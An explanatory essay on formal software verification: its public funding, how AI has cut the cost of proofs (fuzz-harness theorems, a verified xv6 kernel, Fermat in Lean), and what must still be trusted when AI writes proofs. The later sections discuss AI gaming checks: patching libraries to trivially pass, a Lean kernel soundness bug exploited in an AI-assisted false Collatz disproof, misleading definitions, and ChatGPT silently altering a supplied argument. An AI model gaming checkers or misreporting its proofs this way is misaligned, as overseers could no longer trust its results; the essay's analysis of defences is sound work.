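The two accounts are compatible if "hacked" means taking control of the Little Bird from outside or breaking out of the camera partition. The Red Team's account is more useful to anyone planning to put an untrusted AI system in such a partition, because it shows that the partitions held but some of the rules about what the vehicle should do were wrong.

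### What public money bought

Firms had reasons to leave this work to somebody else. Suppose a proof tool costs C to build and would be worth b to each of n firms. If

b < C < n × b,

the tool is worth building, but no firm will build it alone. The nine person-years that the seL4 team spent on tools are a good example, since later projects could use the results without paying for them. Formal models of processors and programming languages are another. Fisher and colleagues describe them as labour-intensive to build but useful to many different applications.

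Firms also couldn't easily spare the time. No product manager would have funded a proof assistant in 1984 for a compiler that would go on sale thirty years later. Fisher and colleagues list delay in reaching the market among the main obstacles to verification, and they doubt that some industries will ever pay for full proofs unless regulators, insurers or the courts force them to.

A 2006 study cited by Fisher and colleagues estimated that the world had fewer than 5,000 experts in formal methods. Universities and public institutes trained most of them, and companies such as Amazon later hired from this small group. But Donaldson complains that academic computer science undervalues building tools, so researchers who build them take a career risk.

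Companies took the lead in funding verification where they would bear the losses from errors themselves, as Intel did after the Pentium recall, or where verified code let them move faster, as at Amazon. Facebook chose a cheaper approach with its Infer tool, which looks for only a few kinds of error, such as using a reference that points to nothing. Infer checks each change to the company's apps in under ten minutes, and programmers must deal with its findings before their code is accepted.

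Rich companies with research laboratories sometimes provided the patient funding these projects needed. Microsoft Research paid for the SMT solver Z3, the Dafny language and the first versions of Lean, and it gave all three away. But a company can stop paying whenever it chooses. Lean now depends largely on a non-profit organisation that philanthropists support.

### The position in 2025 and 2026

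The managers of HACMS hoped that military buyers would start demanding proofs, and that contractors would then use their new skills to make safer pacemakers and insulin pumps. Fisher writes in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that the programme's success led Congress to add a clause to a defence act telling the Pentagon to study its methods. But demand has grown slowly. In its report on the 2026 defence bill, a Senate committee was still directing the Pentagon to write a strategy for moving DARPA's formal methods into production.

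Shull (2026), the Pentagon official responsible for advanced computing and software, sets out the draft strategy in the presentation *Provable Security*. Shull counts more than 20 successful transfers of DARPA's technology to military programmes, and attributes the slow spread to a shortage of experts, a belief that the methods cost too much, and the lack of any policy that rewards their use.

DARPA is now spending on these obstacles as well as on new research. DARPA's *Show Us the Proof* (2023) announced PROVERS, a programme to make proof tools usable by ordinary engineers. BAE Systems won a $6 million contract under it (BAE Systems, 2024). In DARPA's *Resilient Software Systems Capstone*, the agency and the armed services jointly pay for projects of about two years each on equipment already in use. These projects record how much money, time and expertise verification takes, which a sceptical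 buyer would want to know. DARPA also started a smaller programme for defence contractors in June 2025. Breaking Defense's *DARPA aims to make defense firms ‘much, much harder’ to hack* (2025) reported that Fisher, by then a senior DARPA official, said many contractors were "choosing to leave the doors open".

Most of this concerns ordinary software. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is the public funder that set out most directly to verify AI. It launched Safeguarded AI in 2024 with £59 million, under David Dalrymple, first author on *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The programme was meant to build that paper's three-part guarantee. Some teams would develop the mathematical tools, and others would try them in areas such as electricity grids. ARIA also set aside £18 million for a new organisation that would train AI systems to do the modelling and proving.

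ARIA later gave up on that organisation and turned towards general tools for specification and proof. Meanwhile, commercial models had become good at writing proofs without its help, a jump Donaldson dates to late 2025. In May 2026 the programme opened a call for cybersecurity work, and ARIA also funds Donaldson's Keystone project on verified software for running language models. ARIA seems to be moving from the targets that are hardest to specify towards those that most resemble past successes. This is probably sensible, but it leaves less money for the original question of how to guarantee an AI system's effects on the world.

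Private investors have moved faster. In the autumn of 2025, Harmonic and Axiom, two start-ups whose AI writes formal proofs, raised $120 million and $64 million, together more than twice ARIA's budget for Safeguarded AI. Both started with mathematics and hope to sell verified software later. The large AI companies do not publish what they spend on formal proof, but they have a commercial reason to pay for it, because a proof checker can grade a model's work automatically during training. Some are also interested in verified software itself, which Anthropic has studied with the start-up Theorem.

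### Will the verification of AI need a public funder?

This history suggests that verifying AI will need government funding, since seL4, CompCert and HACMS all depended on governments that could wait for results. Cheaper proofs could instead make that funding unnecessary, because a firm can pay for a proof out of its ordinary budget if it costs a few thousand dollars rather than several million. Donaldson, who had never used Lean before, completed a sizeable proof in it with AI's help, and expects that projects which once took heroic effort might soon become mainstream.

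The second prediction seems closer to the truth for code that AI writes. The firm that wants the code also benefits from the proof, and the price is falling. But cheaper proofs don't produce the shared parts. Galois' *Formal Verification Has Become Essential* says that researchers have built dozens of incompatible formal definitions of the C language, so proofs based on different definitions are hard to combine. It argues that the next advances should come from common foundations rather than more isolated proofs. Galois works for DARPA and would gain from such spending, but the inequality above supports its case. When proofs get cheaper, more firms want a good model of a processor, but each would still prefer that another firm pay for it.

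The software around AI models is in between. An AI company will pay to keep each customer's data separate, because it would lose customers after a leak. It has less reason to pay for verified tools that its competitors could use too.

Neither prediction is quite right for the trained model. The missing ingredient is an understanding of what the network has learned, and AI companies already fund research on that. A public funder could pay for the slower and less marketable parts, but it would need more patience than ARIA has shown so far. It would also have less reason for confidence than DARPA had with HACMS, because other people had already shown with seL4 that the central component could exist, and there is no equivalent for trained models.

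Governments might prefer to require proofs instead of funding them, but the Orange Book suggests that a requirement may not be enough. Its A1 standard was precise and achievable, and at least one large company did most of the work needed to meet it, but the agencies that wanted A1 in principle seldom had to buy it. A law requiring proofs about AI systems could fail for the same reason if public bodies kept buying cheaper systems without them. It could also fail more badly, because Digital knew how to meet A1, while nobody knows how to meet a similar standard for a large language model.

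The Pentagon's current plan seems to reflect part of this lesson. Shull proposes five levels of assurance, which resemble the Orange Book's classes. They range from an automatically extracted description of a system's architecture, through a certificate that its code has no memory errors, to proofs of security against defined attacks. Unlike those classes, each level specifies something a contractor must deliver, which the Pentagon could require in contracts for systems it is already buying. A government that buys AI agents could do the same, starting with proofs that suppliers can already produce, such as a proof that an agent cannot access files outside its own partition.

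## Has AI changed what a proof costs?

Suppliers can meet a buyer's demand for proofs only if they can afford to produce them. For years, seL4 was the standard example of what a proof costs, and that cost put most people off.

### The old price

As of 2009, according to Kleppmann, seL4 had 8,700 lines of C, and proving it correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines in the proof assistant Isabelle. That gives

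200,000 / 8,700 ≈ 23 lines of proof per line of C,

8,700 / 20 = 435 lines of C verified per person-year.

At $300,000 per person-year, each line of C cost about $690 to verify. The 20 person-years include nine that the team spent on proof tools, which later projects could reuse. Excluding those nine, the team verified about 790 lines per person-year, but at that rate a million-line program would still take more than 1,200 person-years.

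Other projects had lower ratios. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) puts CompCert's proofs at eight times the length of the compiler, though some counts are closer to three times. The cryptographic library HACL* needed about three lines of code and proof for each line of C it produced, partly because an automatic solver filled in many proof steps.

The length of a proof also depends on how much it has to establish. Daniel Matichuk and colleagues measured about 15,000 theorems, most of them from the seL4 project, in *Empirical Study Towards a Leading Indicator for Cost of Formal Software Verification* (2015). They found that the length of a proof, P, grew with roughly the square of the size of the statement, s, counting the definitions that the statement relies on:

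P ≈ k × s².

If this holds, a statement twice as large needs a proof four times as long, which helps explain why the successful teams kept their specifications narrow.

### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

In October 2026 Anthropic and the start-up Theorem published the largest set of software proofs so far. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks, and Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026) puts the proofs at about 180 million lines of Rocq.

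Nobody wrote specifications for these libraries. All of them belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes open-source software continuously, so each already had at least one fuzz harness. A harness is a short program that takes random bytes, passes them to the library and waits for a crash. The researchers turned 239 of these harnesses into theorems. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, describe how:

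1. A compiler combines the library and the harness into a single program for RISC-V, an open design for processors. It also inserts checks that make the program crash whenever it misuses memory or does something the C language leaves undefined.
2. A tool combines that program with formal models of a RISC-V processor and of a Linux process, and generates the theorem automatically.
3. Claude writes a proof, and Rocq's kernel accepts or rejects it.

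The theorem is roughly that

for every input x smaller than 64 MB, every response r from the operating system and every memory layout m: the program exits normally.

A fuzzer can try only a tiny fraction of these inputs. Some harnesses also check that decompressing a compressed file returns the original, and the theorem covers that property too.

Sometimes the theorem was false because the library had a bug. Claude then patched the library, the tool generated a new theorem for the patched version, and Claude proved it. Claude could easily have cheated by patching the library to do nothing, since a program that does nothing never crashes. The researchers therefore penalised patches, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affected, and audited every patch.

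Claude found hundreds of bugs that years of fuzzing had missed. Some appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzers rarely try. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Claude also went beyond crashes, proving that the Linux kernel's version of zlib follows the published standard for the format, and writing an interpreter for part of the Python language with a proof that it follows a formal description of Python. The interpreter agreed with ordinary Python on 99.95% of 1.7 million random test programs.

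The guarantees are narrow because the models cover only single-threaded programs that contain all their own library code. Most laptops and servers also don't use RISC-V processors, so the theorems are not about the exact programs that people run. Eight days later, another team announced a proof covering a whole program for x86, the design used in most PCs, and noted that x86 is considerably harder to model (Leip, 2026, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*).

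The theorems are also easy to prove. A harness usually calls a few of the library's functions in a fixed order, and the proof covers only that order. Lim and colleagues give the example of a small library that reads data in chunks. Its harness reads once, and the proof succeeds. But if a program reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte source, the second read runs 16 bytes past the end. In the 29 libraries they studied, the harnesses called on average only 22.1% of the available functions.

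Lim and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck has moved from how to prove things to what to prove. Their results only partly support this. AI agents wrote broader harnesses for them, which allow any legal sequence of calls and reach 89.3% of the functions, and these harnesses needed only light review. Lim and colleagues have released them as challenges for others to prove. The proofs will be harder because the prover needs an invariant that holds after any number of calls, much like the invariants that took so much work in seL4. So for library code, a better specification may be fairly easy to write, and the proof may again take most of the effort.

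### A verified operating system in 102 days

The xv6 project makes a better comparison with seL4. xv6 is a small Unix-like operating system that MIT uses for teaching. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, October 2026) describes a proof of its whole kernel. AI agents wrote most of the proof under Kaashoek and Zeldovich's direction. (Zeldovich also worked on the Anthropic study.) The kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, and the proof has about 1.6 million lines of Rocq. The proof took 102 days, including the time to develop MachCSL, the framework for reasoning about the hardware.

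One of the resulting theorems is that

if the user types "echo hello world", the only output the system can produce is "hello world" or one of a listed set of errors.

The proof covers eight processor cores running at once, interrupts at any moment, and power failures followed by a restart. The kernel's memory protection, disk driver and start-up code must all be correct, because a mistake in any of them could change the output. While working on the proof, the researchers found 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash the kernel.

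| | Size of what the proof covers | Lines of proof | Ratio | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 (2009) | 8,700 lines of C | 200,000 | 23 per line | 20 person-years |
| Typical fuzz-test proof (2026) | 18,000 machine instructions | 600,000 | 33 per instruction | A few weeks for all 239 |
| xv6 (2026) | 6,657 lines of C and assembly, or 8,725 instructions | 1.6 million | 240 per line, or 183 per instruction | 102 days |

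The ratios for seL4 and the fuzz tests look similar, but the seL4 ratio counts lines of C, while the fuzz-test ratio counts machine instructions, including checks the compiler inserted. The proofs also establish different things. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel does everything its specification says, while a fuzz-test proof shows only that one use of a library never crashes. By the square rule, the smaller claim should have a much shorter proof. It doesn't, mainly because people and machines write proofs differently. The seL4 team had to write and maintain every line, so they had good reason to look for short arguments. An AI agent can spell out thousands of similar cases, and nobody has to read them. The length of a proof is therefore no longer even a rough measure of its cost.

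Comparing people's time is more useful. If only Kaashoek and Zeldovich worked on xv6, both full time, the project took about 0.56 person-years. That is nearly 12,000 lines of code per person-year, about 27 times the rate for seL4. At $300,000 per person-year, the labor comes to about $25 per line, plus the cost of running the models.

This comparison isn't exact either. The xv6 proof covers things that seL4's left out, such as start-up and several cores working at once. But it doesn't show that information can't leak from one process to another, which seL4's later proofs do. It also doesn't show that the system ever produces output, so a kernel that produced none would satisfy the theorem. The two researchers could also build on 17 more years of other people's work, including an official formal model of RISC-V.

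They also did a lot of the thinking themselves. They designed the layers of the proof, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. But nobody had designed xv6 for verification, and they verified it with few changes besides the bug fixes, whereas the seL4 and Amazon teams had written their software to suit the proof. If that is no longer necessary, far more existing software could be verified.

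### From short exercises to Fermat's Last Theorem

This change happened quickly. In May 2025 Amitayush Thakur and colleagues published CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 short programming problems in Lean. For each problem, a model had to write a specification equivalent to a hidden one, then write a program and prove that it met the specification. The best model completed the whole task for only one problem.

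The benchmark that Bursuc and colleagues published that September was easier in one respect, because it supplied the specifications, 12,504 of them in three languages. Models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, where a solver does much of the proof, but only 27% in Lean, where the model has to write out the proof. On an older set of Dafny tasks, the best score had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year.

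These tasks were tiny compared with a project on the Signal messaging app, reported in November 2026. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026), whose first author also helped create CLEVER, describes how AI agents at Google DeepMind produced about 6.5 million lines of Lean about Signal's encryption. The proofs connect security properties of the protocol to the machine code of the library that implements it. One of these properties is forward secrecy, which means that an attacker who steals today's keys cannot read yesterday's messages.

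The clearest evidence that AI can handle intricate proofs comes from mathematics. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof, which was 129 pages long, in 1995. Mathematicians began a project to write it out in Lean in 2024 and expected it to take years. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude did it in 11 days, writing 13 million lines of Lean and proving 29,500 intermediate theorems.

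A person gave occasional directions, such as which theorem to prove next. The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped cooperating. The agents succeeded after the team gave them a shared map of which theorems depended on which others and which were still unproved.

Anthropic puts the total at about six billion output tokens, or roughly 460 for each line of Lean. At an assumed $50 per million output tokens, that would cost $300,000, the same as one person-year at the rate above. If the fuzz-test proofs used as many tokens per line, their 180 million lines would have taken about 83 billion tokens and cost about $4 million, or $17,000 per harness. This rough guess could easily be too high, because proofs about machine code are probably more repetitive than proofs in number theory.

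Averages like these can hide expensive failures. Fiducia's *I Spent $3,000 on Claude Trying to Prove a Theorem* describes a smaller project, an attempt to prove in Rocq that two ways of describing borrowed data in the Rust programming language agree. Claude proved most cases easily but got stuck on the one where a program moves a value from one place to another. Over four days, it tried four approaches and compiled its attempts more than 3,000 times, but five lemmas remained unproved.

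A student then finished the proof in two days, which would cost about $2,400 at $300,000 per person-year. The student kept the definitions from Claude's last attempt and replaced the rest with a simpler argument. By the project's estimate, Claude had quickly done 80% of the work, and the other 20% used 95% of the money. Claude had kept trying small variations of the same idea, because an error message from Rocq shows which step failed but not whether the whole approach is wrong.

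A team starting such a proof can't easily tell which kind of lemma it has. This is the old problem of not knowing how close a proof is to completion. AI hasn't removed that problem, but it has made getting stuck cheaper. The later projects suggest that teams get stuck less often with stronger models and better organisation.

### Kleppmann's prediction, a year later

Kleppmann predicted in December 2025 that AI would make proofs vastly cheaper and so bring formal verification into the mainstream. At the time an expert still had to guide the models, but Kleppmann expected full automation within a few years. He guessed that only a few hundred people in the world could write proofs like seL4's.

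His prediction about cost came true faster than he expected, at least for proofs of simple properties. The fuzz-test project appeared ten months later, and Claude wrote its proofs without an expert guiding each one. A harder proof like xv6's still needed experts, though far fewer of them.

It is less clear that verification is becoming mainstream. Most of the large projects come from AI companies or from researchers who already knew the field well. There are some signs of wider use. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool, asked a model to formalise another of the company's products and got 16 bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. But Tolmach and Klaus point out that such a run finds bugs without showing that the code is correct. They are right about this, although they work for a company that sells verification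 and so have an interest in saying that experts are still needed.

Kleppmann thought the last obstacle would be cultural, because engineers would have to realise these methods had become practical. That is a reasonable guess about new code, but for older code, someone also has to work out what the program is supposed to do.

A bolder claim is that verification no longer costs extra and actually saves money. This is true whenever

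C < D,

where C is the cost of the proof, including repairs to it, and D is the cost of the testing, reviews and bug fixes that it replaces. Before AI could write proofs, it was already roughly true of Intel's Core i7 team, which replaced most of its testing with proof.

AI lowers C in many more cases. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a Rocq proof that any transaction accepted by the company's payment system can pay its fees. The proof took four person-weeks by hand in July 2025, or about $23,000 at the rate above. The company would not be surprised if agents could now do more than 95% of the work, which would cut the labour to around $1,200. This is an expectation, not a measurement, and it leaves out the time spent deciding what to prove.

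### Testing is getting cheaper too

AI also lowers the cost of finding bugs without proofs, which weakens the case for verification. A company doesn't choose between a proof and nothing. It compares a proof with the best testing it can buy, and the proof is worth the extra money only if

(p_test − p_proof) × L > C_proof − C_test,

where p_test and p_proof are the chances of a costly failure after testing and after verification, L is the loss from that failure, and the C terms are the costs of the two methods.

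As an invented example, suppose a failure would cost $10 million, and ordinary testing leaves a 2% chance of it while a proof leaves 0.1%. The proof is then worth up to $190,000 more than the testing. If AI-assisted testing lowers the 2% to 0.5%, that difference falls to $40,000. In either case, a proof that costs a few thousand dollars would be worth buying and one as expensive as seL4's would not. So the cost of proofs has to fall faster than the value they add, which has probably happened so far for simple properties like the absence of crashes.

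AI-assisted testing has improved quickly. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that language models found over 85% of the vulnerabilities in CyberGym, an academic benchmark, in 2026, up from under 20% in early 2025. *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026), from the security firm Trail of Bits, calls finding bugs "the easy part". The firm used OpenAI's Codex to run cryptographic libraries against each other and look for differences, which exposed several faults.

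Language models are getting better at finding logic bugs, in which a program breaks its own unwritten rules without crashing. Fuzzers usually miss these bugs, and proofs find them only if somebody has written the rule down. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compared four ways of using language models to look for them, and the simplest worked best. Testing may keep an advantage over proof for these bugs for some time, because it doesn't need a complete specification.

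There are still two good reasons to prefer proofs. First, attackers can use the same tools. If anyone can search a library for bugs at low cost, a bug that nobody would have noticed in 2020 is much more dangerous, and removing most of the bugs may not be enough. Second, somebody has to deal with everything that testing finds. Anthropic's models had found more than 29,000 possible vulnerabilities by October 2026, but people had reviewed only about 6,000. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 to the developers of the affected software and knew of fixes for only 629, about 12%.

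A proof that a library never crashes needs no such review, only a check of what it claims. But proofs don't avoid the backlog entirely, because whenever Claude had to patch a library first, the theorem is about the patched version, and users benefit only after the developers accept the patch.

The 123 libraries had been fuzzed for years and still contained hundreds of bugs, so proof clearly beat ordinary fuzzing. That doesn't settle which method is better value. The fairer comparison would be with an AI bug-finder given the same number of tokens for the same code.

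### The cost of modelling the world

Every proof about a running program also needs a model of what the program runs on. If the model costs F to build and each of n proofs costs c, the average cost per proof is

F/n + c.

AI has greatly lowered c, so F now matters more. The fuzz-test proofs spread F across 239 theorems, which all used the same models of RISC-V and Linux. Raising their 64 MB limit only means generating the theorems again and repeating the proofs, but covering programs with several threads would require a new model. The Signal proofs rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and definitions of the processor, which people have to get right. Kaashoek and Zeldovich started from the official model of RISC-V and still had to add models of shared memory, disks, interrupts and power failures. They also found a bug in the official model.

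AI can also help build models. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 agents copy the standard Python interpreter into Lean, function by function. Python has no precise written definition, so the agents compared each copy with the real interpreter on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything about it. By November 2026, they had covered 16% of the interpreter in 613,318 lines of Lean and had produced 418 bug reports. About 55 of the bugs could crash the interpreter or corrupt its memory.

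This works because a computer can run the real interpreter millions of times cheaply. We can't compare a model of a hospital or a city street with the real thing in the same way. Each observation takes time, and the rare events that matter most for safety may not appear in the data. For those environments, F may hardly have changed, and most of the cost would remain even if the proof were free.

### Cheap proofs and trained models

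The cost of a proof is roughly its length times the cost per line. AI has lowered the cost per line so much that people can now afford proofs of millions of lines. But a proof about a trained network can still be too long. If a proof about even a 300-unit ACAS Xu network needed one line for each on/off combination of its units, it would have 2^300 lines, and cutting the cost per line by a factor of a million would make no practical difference.

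A short proof needs an argument that covers many cases at once. Claude had one for Fermat's Last Theorem because it followed a simplified version of the argument Wiles had published three decades earlier. The two researchers supplied the plan for the xv6 proof, and the kernel's programmers had written each function for a purpose. Nobody has a comparable argument for a large language model.

AI has made it easier to build tools such as Vibecheck for verifying networks, but these tools can't replace that argument. An AI might eventually find one, but it would first have to work out what the network has learned. None of the projects that made code so much easier to prove correct attempted that.

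## What must still be trusted when AI writes the proofs?

The people who verified seL4 would have wanted to notice and correct any theorem that was easy to prove only for a trivial reason, because others were going to rely on the kernel. A company that trains a model to write proofs can reward it whenever the proof checker accepts its work. The model then gets the same reward for a meaningful theorem, a theorem that holds for a trivial reason, and a false theorem that the checker wrongly accepts.

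When AI writes the proofs, the trusted base still includes the checker, the axioms and the definitions. In principle it shouldn't matter who wrote a proof, because a proof assistant never relies on the author's honesty. But until recently the trusted base mostly had to withstand honest mistakes, which are very unlikely to hit a flaw in the checker by chance. A model that tries thousands of variations until one succeeds is more likely to find such a flaw.

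### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a disproof in Lean, produced with AI assistance. Lean and a separately written checker, nanoda, both accepted it, but it was invalid because it exploited a mistake in Lean's kernel, as de Moura explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026).

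Lean users can define new types of object, and a definition can have parameters. A list, for example, has a parameter for the type of its elements. The kernel rewrites some complicated definitions into simpler ones before it checks them. If a parameter made no difference to the objects themselves, it disappeared in the rewriting, and the kernel never checked what the user had put there. By hiding a meaningless expression in that place, a user could prove False, a statement that should have no proof. In Lean's logic

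False ⇒ P, for every statement P,

so the kernel would then accept a proof of anything.

Someone typing an ordinary proof could not have triggered the bug, because the part of Lean that prepares input for the kernel would have rejected the expression. The disproof used a program that sent the definition straight to the kernel. De Moura argues against restricting such programs, since a determined cheat could also tamper with Lean's files or the computer's memory, so the kernel has to reject bad input by itself.

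Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported it on 28 July. Lean's developers fixed the bug within an hour and released a corrected version the same day. The release note for Lean (2026) warns that the bug worked even against comparator, a tool recommended for checking untrusted proofs.

Nanoda failed because of a different bug. It checked the place that the kernel skipped, but its bug let through an expression that the disproof used. Nanoda's bug was fixed a week before anyone reported the kernel's, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the disproof. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda.

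### How much do extra checkers help?

Suppose two checkers would wrongly accept a false proof with probabilities q₁ and q₂. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that both accept it is

q₁ × q₂.

If two checkers each failed once in a thousand times, and their failures were independent, they would fail together once in a million. But their mistakes may not be independent. The checker lean4lean had the same bug as Lean's kernel because its developer had copied that part of the kernel's design. Multiplying the failure rates also doesn't work when a model keeps searching for something both checkers accept.

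In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026), who created Isabelle, wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a false proof that the main kernel accepted. He compared using a second checker to towing a spare car that also breaks down. Two days later de Moura reported that an OpenAI system specialised in security had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that the independent checker nanoda caught all of them. Nobody had used these mistakes in a published proof, but they show that a second checker can help.

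Lean's developers then applied formal verification to the checker itself. De Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) describes con-leche, a proof checker that Claude wrote and proved consistent under the close supervision of the Lean developer Joachim Breitner. The theorem is that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so it cannot accept a proof of False unless set theory is inconsistent. Con-leche takes about 100 seconds to check all of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.

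The proof does not cover the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. A compiler bug would now have to affect both languages in the same way. Lean's official kernel checked con-leche's proof. This is slightly circular, but a kernel bug would matter only if it happened to hide a real mistake in con-leche.

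After the Collatz episode, de Moura predicted more such episodes because "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels" (Openwall, 2026). By December, Breitner had still not seen an AI agent exploit a Lean bug without being asked (*Riemann con leche*, 2026). So models can clearly exploit such bugs, but there is little sign so far that they do so unasked. Because there are several current checkers, two of them verified, the checker is probably now the most reliable part of the trusted base.

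### Extra axioms and skipped checks

Lean has legitimate features that let a user avoid proving something, so cheating doesn't require a bug. Sonny's *What “Lean-Verified” Means, and What It Does Not* demonstrates this with seven tiny files, and Lean reports a successful build for each.

| What the file does | What exposes the trick |
|---|---|
| Proves 2 + 2 = 4 honestly | Nothing to expose |
| Adds 2 + 2 = 5 as an axiom | The list of axioms |
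| Proves 2 + 2 = 5 with a placeholder for the missing proof | A warning, and the list of axioms |
| Turns off the kernel's check, then proves 2 + 2 = 5 | Running the stored proof through a checker again |
| Proves 2 + 2 = 5 in a number system whose only number is 0 | Reading the statement |
| Proves 2 + 2 = 5 after changing "+" to add an extra 1 | Reading the definitions |
| Proves that 1 is prime, using a definition that forgets to exclude it | Reading the definition |

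Automatic audits deal with the first three tricks. Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on, and most Lean mathematics needs only three standard ones, so an auditor can reject any others. The file that turned off the kernel's check listed no nonstandard axioms, so an audit also has to run the proof through a checker again.

Relying on what Lean displays is also unwise. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a fault in a text-handling function outside the kernel. The firm used it to make Lean show check marks beside a very short, nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

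### Definitions that do not mean what their names suggest

No checker can catch the last three tricks in the table, because their theorems are true. For example, 2 + 2 = 5 is true in a number system with only one number.

A more realistic example concerns Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately wrote a misleading version in Lean. In essence, it replaced p + q = n with

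(p + q) − n = 0.

The equations p + q = n and p + q − n = 0 look equivalent but differ in Lean, whose natural numbers have no negatives, so subtracting a larger number from a smaller one gives 0. With p = q = 3 and n = 20, the left side of the second equation is 6 − 20, which Lean evaluates as 0. The primes 3 and 3 therefore satisfy that equation for every even n from 6 upwards, which makes this version of Goldbach's conjecture, a famous open problem, easy to prove. All six checkers accepted the proof.

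Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, sets out four questions to ask about an AI-written proof:

1. Does the formal statement match the claim in ordinary language?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement, and not a similar one?
4. Is the proof valid, according to several checkers?

Compiling a proof can be an obstacle. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to examine its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend him a machine with 96 processor cores.

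The first question is often the hardest. Buzzard gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that is wrong because it doesn't exclude zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. That mistake is harmless, since nobody can prove a false statement. A mistake that makes the statement easier to prove, as in the Goldbach example, is more dangerous. Mistakes are also easier to miss in longer statements. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem, currently needs over 10,000 lines of definitions beyond those in Mathlib.

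The start-up Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 5,600 lines of AI-written code define the groups on the list, and Buzzard has met nobody who claims to have checked all the definitions carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. That makes some sense, because if a definition described the wrong group, the right one would probably be missing from the list and the theorem would be false. But a definition that was too broad could make the theorem easier to prove.

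Sometimes the formal statement isn't the theorem the paper advertises. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. For about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper claims to settle a question open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and Buzzard has no particular reason to expect the rest to fail the tests. But a reader who saw only that the papers came with Lean code could easily assume that the code proves their main results.

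### The dispute over Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. A long-standing question was whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning its speed becomes infinite in a finite time. In September 2026 OpenAI proved that it can. It released a formal proof in Lean alongside its paper, as Cook noted in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026).

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem but deny that it verifies the argument in the paper. Their example is the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1, which is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a "proof" of this that wrongly factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asked for that argument in Lean. ChatGPT used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and Lean accepted the result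 even though the proof ChatGPT had been given was wrong.

They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's work. One lemma in the paper bounds the solution of an auxiliary equation, u, in terms of its input, F. If ‖F‖ₖ measures the size of F and its first k derivatives, the two versions are

paper: ‖u‖ₘ ≤ C · ‖F‖ₘ₊₄,

Lean: ‖u‖ₘ ≤ K · ‖F‖ₘ₊₅.

The Lean version of the paper's lemma needs one more derivative, so it proves less. It was evidently enough for the final theorem, but it doesn't confirm the lemma as the paper states it. Elsewhere the Lean code bounds the effect of pressure with a substantially different argument. Bastounis and colleagues say the paper needs the usual peer review, but they don't claim it is wrong. The mismatch matters to mathematicians, who want to learn from the argument, but less for software, whose users rely on the theorem and rarely need a readable proof.

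Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation in general is "harder than any computational problem". Suppose a textbook takes some polynomial p and defines n as the smallest natural number for which

p(n, x₁, ..., x₉) = 0

has no solution in natural numbers. It then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but the remark makes sense only if such an n exists. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide this for every polynomial, even if it could solve the halting problem, the classic unsolvable problem of deciding whether any given program will ever stop. More elaborate definitions make the question harder still, without limit.

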